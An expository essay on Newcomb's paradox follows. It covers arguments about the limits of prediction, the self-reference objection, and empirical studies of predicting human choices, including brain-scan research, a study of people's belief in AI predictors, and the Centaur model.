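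These demands can conflict. Suppose the predictor and the chooser each need to carry out more steps than the other. If the predictor can carry out 1,000 steps and the chooser 900, the predictor finishes, the chooser never discovers the forecast, and the forecast can be correct. If the chooser can instead carry out 1,100, the chooser finishes and the predictor has to guess. They can't both finish, whatever the numbers. Lewis and Richardson therefore accept that for any predictor there could be a chooser who escapes prediction, and for any chooser a predictor who succeeds. They deny that it follows that there could be a single chooser whom *no* predictor could predict.

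Scriven might reply that the chooser can keep calculating for as long as necessary. Lewis and Richardson answer that if the predictor can do the same, and the chooser's and predictor's demands really are incompatible, neither will ever stop. A chooser who could outlast every possible predictor would have to be capable of endless calculation, and Lewis and Richardson don't accept that this is possible even in principle.

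Newcomb's chooser has one advantage, since the predictor must finish before it fills the box and the chooser may have plenty of time to think afterwards. But more calculation won't make up for missing information. The chooser normally hasn't seen their own brain scan and doesn't know how the predictor interprets it. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) suggests that a reliable predictor would need something amounting to a copy of the chooser. If so, working out the prediction would be even harder, because the chooser would have to work through what their own copy does.

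Choosers who can't work out the prediction could still toss a coin, which Scriven recommends to anyone unsure what the predictor knows. Nozick's rule about randomising removes the reward for doing so.

The few choosers with the information and computing power to work out their forecasts and defy them could lower the predictor's accuracy only in proportion to their numbers. If 2 percent of choosers did this, and the predictor was 99 percent accurate about everyone else, it would be right about 97 percent of the time overall.

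### Tasks on which every algorithm fails

In 2008 the physicist David Wolpert published a more general result about the limits of prediction. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, state it as the theorem that any given prediction algorithm must fail on at least one prediction task. They say that the result "does not resolve Newcomb's paradox". The theorem does not rule out Newcomb's predictor, because the task an algorithm fails on need not be predicting who will take one box.

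They do borrow that work's way of describing games in which the players set probabilities. On their account, one-boxers and two-boxers have different games in mind. The one-boxer assumes that the predictor controls how the forecast depends on the act, and that the chooser controls how likely each act is. The two-boxer assumes that the chooser can set the probability of each act independently of the forecast, and that the predictor controls only how likely each forecast is.

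Nobody can play both games at once. Suppose a chooser takes both boxes with probability 3/4 whatever the forecast. The forecast then carries no information about the act, and the predictor can't always be right. More generally, if the predictor is better than chance and equally accurate about both acts, the act can be independent of the forecast only if the chooser is certain to perform one particular act. Wolpert and Benford conclude that the problem is badly posed until someone specifies which game is being played, and that neither free will nor the predictor's exact accuracy matters.

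Wolpert and Benford's mathematics shows that a chooser can't have this kind of independence from a predictor who is good at predicting them. But two-boxers don't need to claim it. Joyce's two-boxer accepts that the act and the forecast are correlated, and takes both boxes because the act can't *cause* the forecast. Wolpert and Benford set causation aside as a controversial notion, so they don't address this argument for taking both boxes.

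### A transparent box

In a well-known variant, both boxes are transparent, so the chooser can see whether the million is there and infer the forecast. If the predictor simply fills the box when it expects one-boxing, the same difficulty arises as with Bob. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) considers a chooser who takes one box if and only if the million is absent. Every forecast about this chooser is false. Describing the predictor's accuracy as a mere correlation doesn't avoid the difficulty, because this chooser would break the correlation too.

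The usual repair is to change what the predictor forecasts. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), it fills the box if and only if it believes that the chooser would take just that box *upon seeing both boxes full*. With a predictor who is always right about this, the four rules now lead to these results:

| Chooser's rule | If the million is there | If it is not | What the predictor does | Winnings |
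|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | Takes one | Takes one | Fills the box | $1,000,000 |
| Always two-box | Takes both | Takes both | Leaves it empty | $1,000 |
| Conform | Takes one | Takes both | Fills the box | $1,000,000 |
| Defy | Takes both | Takes one | Leaves it empty | $0 |

The defier no longer makes the prediction false. The predictor correctly judges that they would take both boxes if they saw the million, so it leaves the box empty. They then take only the empty box, but the prediction was about what they would do with a full one. This is the same remedy as the conditional forecast about Covid-19. It makes accurate prediction possible even when the chooser sees the result, but the forecast is never tested on anyone who finds the box empty.

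### Whether Newcomb's problem is the Liar in disguise

Slezak thinks self-reference is at the bottom of the ordinary problem too, even with the box closed. On his account, the predictor is a mirror in which choosers meet their own decisions, and the appearance of a second player hides the fact that they are playing against themselves. Slezak sets this out in two statements:

- I choose the opposite of whatever the predictor predicts.
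- The predictor predicts whatever I choose.

Substituting the second into the first gives "I choose the opposite of whatever I choose". He compares this with the Liar paradox ("This sentence is false"). If the comparison holds, there is no right choice, and the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory is irrelevant.

The two statements do contradict each other, but only the second comes from Newcomb's problem. Nozick didn't stipulate the first, that the chooser does the opposite of what the predictor expects. One-boxers hope that the predictor correctly predicted their choice. If the first statement becomes "I choose whatever the predictor predicts", substituting the second into it gives "I choose whatever I choose", which is not a paradox.

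Slezak could say that two-boxers are at least *trying* to outwit the predictor. Some are, and their reasoning can look circular, but it stops at taking both boxes. Someone inclined to take one box thinks that the million is probably in it, so they might as well take both. Then it occurs to them that the predictor will have foreseen this and left the box empty. That is no reason to go back to taking only that box, because on the two-boxer's own principles, taking both is still $1,000 better.

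Death in Damascus fits Slezak's diagnosis much better, because the man trying to avoid Death does want to falsify the forecast. His reasoning may never reach a stable conclusion, but what happens is not contradictory. He doesn't know the forecast, so he can't act on his wish to defy it, and he ends up in one place or the other. Death could predict travellers' choices almost perfectly even if they were all trying to prove him wrong.

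## How accurately human choices can be predicted

Death and Newcomb's predictor can be as accurate as their thought experiments require. Testing whether a real predictor could do as well requires first deciding how to measure accuracy. Suppose that 90 percent of people take both boxes. A predictor who writes "two boxes" every time, without examining anyone, is right 90 percent of the time but wrong about every one-boxer. Because this predictor always leaves the closed box empty, a chooser's decision is no evidence about what is in it, and even an evidential decision theorist should take both boxes.

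A predictor that forecast two boxes for everyone would not create a Newcomb problem, even if it were right 90 percent of the time, because its forecast would not depend on the individual. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, whom Neal quotes, at first saw no puzzle in a predictor with that accuracy, because he thought almost everyone would take both boxes and the predictor could forecast that. He later admitted that he was "factually mistaken" about how people choose. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* cites a 2020 survey in which about 31 percent of philosophers favoured one box and about 40 percent favoured two.

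Newcomb's problem requires a predictor that is highly accurate both for people who take one box and for people who take two. If it is accurate only for two-boxers, a one-boxer can't count on finding the million, and if it is accurate only for one-boxers, a two-boxer may well find the million too.

### Forecasting from groups

A predictor using ordinary statistics can do better than one that makes the same prediction for everyone. In one of Neal's examples, 80 percent of people belong to a group in which 5 percent one-box, and the other 20 percent belong to a group in which 55 percent do, so 15 percent of people one-box overall. The predictor knows only which group each person is in.

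| Method | Right overall | Right about one-boxers | Right about two-boxers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "two boxes" for everyone | 85% | 0% | 100% |
| Forecast the more common choice in each group | 87% | 73% | 89% |
| Adjust the forecasts until both accuracies match | 77% | 77% | 77% |

For the last row, the predictor forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 13.9 percent of the larger one. Both methods that use the groups are accurate enough for the evidential argument, unlike the constant forecast. The overall scores don't show this difference, since the second method beats the constant forecast by only two points and the third scores worse.

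To use such a method, the predictor needs to know how often each group one-boxes. It can't find out by asking people, because what they say about a hypothetical million may differ from what they would do with a real one. Neal's predictor therefore has to deceive a sample of people. It uses faked evidence to convince them that they face a predictor with a certain accuracy, then watches what they choose. If it can't predict their choices that accurately, it claims a lower accuracy to a new sample, and repeats this until it can achieve the accuracy it claims. In principle, it might not find such an accuracy above 50 percent, though Neal thinks this unlikely.

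More detailed groups should give better forecasts, but the number of groups grows quickly. Twenty yes-or-no facts about each person define more than a million groups. A statistical model in which the facts and the choice interact only in pairs needs just 231 numbers, but it is only roughly true.

Forecasts of this kind also fail to produce a Newcomb problem if choosers know too much about them. Viger and colleagues imagined a game show in which, in one scene, Cassandra asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. Neal points out that this contestant knows how most such students choose, so she can work out that the closed box is empty before deciding. If the predictor uses groups that people can't tell whether they belong to, such as those based on brain volume or a gene, the contestant's choice can still be evidence about the forecast.

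### Newcomb's problem in the laboratory

The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky put a version of the problem to 40 people in *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992). The participants had just answered several dozen questions about the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The experimenters then told them that a program developed at MIT had analysed their answers and predicted whether they would take only Box B or both boxes. Box A held 20 points, and Box B held either 250 points or none. So far, they said, 92 percent of the people who took only Box B had found the 250 points, compared with 17 percent of those who took both.

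Of the 40 participants, 65 percent took one box and 35 percent took both. But there was no program, so the experiment measured what people do when they believe in a predictor, not how well one would perform. Neal adds that only about a dollar was at stake and participants had little reason to think for long, since the whole session took about 40 minutes.

Shafir and Tversky afterwards found a simple rule, based only on earlier questionnaire answers, that would have correctly classified 70 percent of the one-boxers and 71 percent of the two-boxers. Predicting "one box" for everyone would have been right 65 percent of the time, so the rule is only about five points more accurate overall. But it does roughly equally well with both kinds of chooser, and with these prizes, an accuracy above 54 percent is enough to favour one-boxing on the evidential formula. Neal notes that the rule would probably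 be less accurate for other people, because Shafir and Tversky chose it using the same 40 people they tested it on. Still, it is the closest that either of the Newcomb experiments described here comes to a working predictor.

A predictor also can't assume that the proportion of one-boxers stays the same. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports that 74 percent of the 652 readers who answered Gardner's column chose one box, as did 17 of the 19 participants in a 1979 experiment. In the first of the paper's own two studies, a majority again took one box, but in the second a majority took both. The likely reason, according to the paper, is that the second study did more to rule out the idea that the choice causes the earlier prediction. Someone who relied on the first study to predict "one box" for everyone would have been wrong about most people in the second.

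People are also more likely to take one box when they believe their choice has been predicted. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, ran four online studies with 1,305 people. As in 1992, no choices were actually predicted. In the basic task, Box A held $1 and Box B held either $3 or nothing. When participants thought an AI system had predicted their choice, 41 of 100 took one box, compared with 26 of 100 when they thought a random wheel had filled the box. A larger study found a wider gap, with 42 to 45 percent against 15 percent.

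These one-boxers may not have been following the evidential argument. With prizes of $1 and $3, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff only if the predictor is right more than two thirds of the time. Participants in the larger study put the AI's accuracy at about 62 or 63 percent on average, and one-boxers and two-boxers gave similar estimates. At 62 percent, taking one box is worth $1.86 on average and taking both is worth $2.14. Many of the one-boxers therefore seem to have given up the dollar with less confidence in the predictor than evidential decision theory requires. Views about free will and determinism made no detectable difference to what people chose.

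In the last of the four studies, 201 people faced the same choice in each of five rounds and learned after each one what the AI had predicted. The AI always predicted one-boxing for some of them and two-boxing for the rest, whatever they did. Its accuracy still rose from 50.7 to 59.2 percent, because people who kept finding Box B empty gradually began taking both boxes, so the forecast of two-boxing came true more often. Naito and Shirado warn that an observer who saw only the rising accuracy might conclude that the system was learning more about its subjects.

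### Choices read from the brain

Neuroscientists have tried to predict choices by examining the chooser, as Nozick's predictor does, rather than using a questionnaire, though the choices were much simpler. In *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (2008), Chun Siong Soon and colleagues scanned the brains of 14 people who pressed a left or right button whenever they felt like it. Using activity near the front of the brain, the researchers could predict which button a person would press with about 60 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing, several seconds before the person reported having decided.

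If a predictor could do that well in Newcomb's problem, it would exceed the 50.05 percent threshold. But doing better than guessing is easy, because people who try to press buttons spontaneously fall into patterns. When Martin Lages and Katarzyna Jaworska (2012) repeated the task without a scanner, they found that a person's previous presses predicted the next one about as well as the brain scans had.

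Another line of research uses the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity that precedes a voluntary movement. In *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements* (2016), Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues trained a computer to detect this build-up in people who were about to press a pedal. The computer then switched on a red light, which meant they should stay still. Even after the computer had detected the build-up, people could often cancel the movement up to about a fifth of a second before it began, so this early signal did not commit them to moving. Aaron Schurger and colleagues had argued in 2012 that much of the build-up is random fluctuation, which triggers a movement when it gets high enough.

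The larger difficulty is that nobody in these experiments had a reason to prefer left to right, or to act now rather than a second later. *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (Maoz et al., 2019) compared arbitrary choices between two charities with choices that could affect which one received $1,000. The readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary choices but was largely absent before the ones that mattered. Someone who has spent an hour on the dominance argument is much more like the people whose choices mattered. The readiness potential also appears so late that the chooser has no time to reconsider.

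### A model trained on ten million choices

Laboratory choices that do involve reasons are a better comparison. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) describes Centaur, a language model further trained on records of 160 psychology experiments, covering more than 60,000 people and over ten million choices. Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than existing cognitive models did, and it generalized to new cover stories and some entirely new tasks. In one test it predicted human responses with 64 percent accuracy but the responses of artificial agents with only 35 percent, so what it had learned was partly specific to people.

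Much simpler rules can sometimes predict choices as well as Centaur does. In one experiment, people chose between two products using ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. Centaur's makers compared several models of these choices using a score that penalises poor fit and complexity, so lower is better. Centaur scored 72.5. A rule that picks the product with more good ratings, and breaks ties by following the best expert, scored 181.7. The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted well and the rule had missed. In all of them, people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. When the researchers combined the two parts of the rule into a weighted average, its score fell to 71.7, about the same as Centaur's, though they had needed Centaur to find this improvement.

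This suggests that a predictor might not need to reconstruct anyone's thoughts. In most experiments, though, the options change from one trial to the next, and a model can predict a good deal just by working out which option people in general find more attractive. In Newcomb's problem everybody faces the same two boxes, so that knowledge only lets the predictor make the same prediction for everyone. To do better, the predictor has to know how people differ from one another. Centaur's training data contained little information about age, personality or social background, which its makers say they would like to add.

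### Repeating the deliberation

Neal doubts that statistics could predict choices with an accuracy like 99.99 percent, though it is unclear how far they can go. Some people's choices may depend on whether a particular memory comes to mind, or whether their pencil breaks halfway through a calculation, and tables of frequencies don't cover such details. To account for them, the predictor would have to measure the chooser's brain and the room they will sit in, then simulate the coming hour on a fast computer before the hour begins.

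There may be physical limits to this. Leslie, in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, points out that X-raying a brain in enough detail would probably fry it, and that tiny errors of measurement can quickly grow into large ones. Quantum theory also forbids making a perfect copy of an unknown physical state without disturbing the original. A copy might not have to be perfect, however. If thinking depends only on fairly coarse features of the brain, an approximate simulation could usually reach the same decision, and nobody yet knows whether it does. Neal's guess is that a simulation could be very like the chooser and still, for some people, have a substantial chance of choosing differently. (A digital chooser in a digital room would pose no such difficulty, since the predictor could copy the program and run the copy first.)

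The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* that a reliable predictor would need a copy of the chooser, because people can base their choice on anything they like, such as whether the name of an obscure childhood friend has an odd or even number of letters. To always be right, the predictor would have to be able to work out anything about the chooser that might affect the choice. Aaronson calls this task "you-complete", by analogy with "complete" problems in computer science, which are the hardest in their class and whose solution would also solve all the others.

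If Aaronson is right, the deliberation happens twice, once in the original person and once in a simulated copy, and neither can tell which one they are. The copy has the same thoughts as the original, including the belief that the boxes are already in place. But if the person deliberating is the copy, the real box has not been filled yet, and deciding on one box will cause the predictor to put the million in. Neal published a similar argument in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, where he credits Aaronson with describing the idea in a blog post in November 2005. Neal also answers the two-boxer's argument about an imaginary friend who can see into the closed box. The friend may not exist inside the simulation, and a simulated friend who understood the situation would advise taking one box.

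Neal has since worked out what causal decision theory recommends. Suppose the chooser thinks they are equally likely to be the original or the copy. One-boxing loses them $1,000 if they are the original, but gains the original $1,000,000 if they are the copy. On average, one-boxing is better by $499,500, and this calculation doesn't depend on the predictor's accuracy. One-boxing is better whenever the chance of being the copy is more than about one in a thousand.

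This is a causal argument for one-boxing that needs no influence on the past, but it relies on strong premises. The simulation must be conscious, which follows if having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. Someone who denies that a simulation can be conscious can be sure of being the original, and should reason as before. The simulation must also care what happens to the original, since the simulation will presumably cease to exist once it has chosen. Neal thinks it would be bizarre if it didn't. Also, a chooser who is unsure whether the boxes have been filled is arguably not facing Newcomb's problem, because the problem stipulates that they have.

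### Whether a predictor needs a copy

Aaronson's argument shows what it would take to predict every way a person *might* choose. But hardly anyone would decide by counting the letters in a friend's name, and the predictor only has to get one of two answers right. Suppose that 98 percent of people decide by weighing the familiar arguments, in ways that a good enough psychologist could foresee without fail, and that the other 2 percent use some private method that the psychologist can only guess at. The psychologist would be right about half of the second group by luck, and so about 99 percent of all people, without simulating anybody. Nobody has shown that people are anything like this predictable in advance, and a rule that is right about 70 percent of questionnaire-takers falls far short. But this is a gap in the evidence about how people reason, and the possibility of odd methods isn't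 enough to show that 99 percent accuracy would require copying people.

Following David Lewis, Leslie suggests that a predictor can use other people as rough copies of the chooser, since watching what one person does with the boxes gives some indication of what the next will do. Leslie adds that if a computer is wrong 8 percent of the time, it makes no difference to the chooser whether the cause is an irregular power supply or a crude model of them. That seems wrong, because a crude model may fail repeatedly with one kind of person, whereas a faulty power supply, like the air pressure in Stern's example, has nothing to do with who is choosing.

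The prediction method also affects whether the chooser could be a copy. A table of frequencies cannot deliberate, and another person facing the same choice knows that they are not the chooser. If the predictor uses either of these methods, the chooser has no reason to suspect that they are a copy, and Aaronson's causal reason for one-boxing disappears. Neal therefore recommends taking both boxes from a predictor who uses groups and one box from a predictor who simulates thought. Neal does not discuss choosers who only suspect a simulation, but the same arithmetic applies to them. If they would give themselves even odds of being the copy when one exists, they should take one box once they think there is more than about a 0.2 percent chance that the predictor simulates conscious people.
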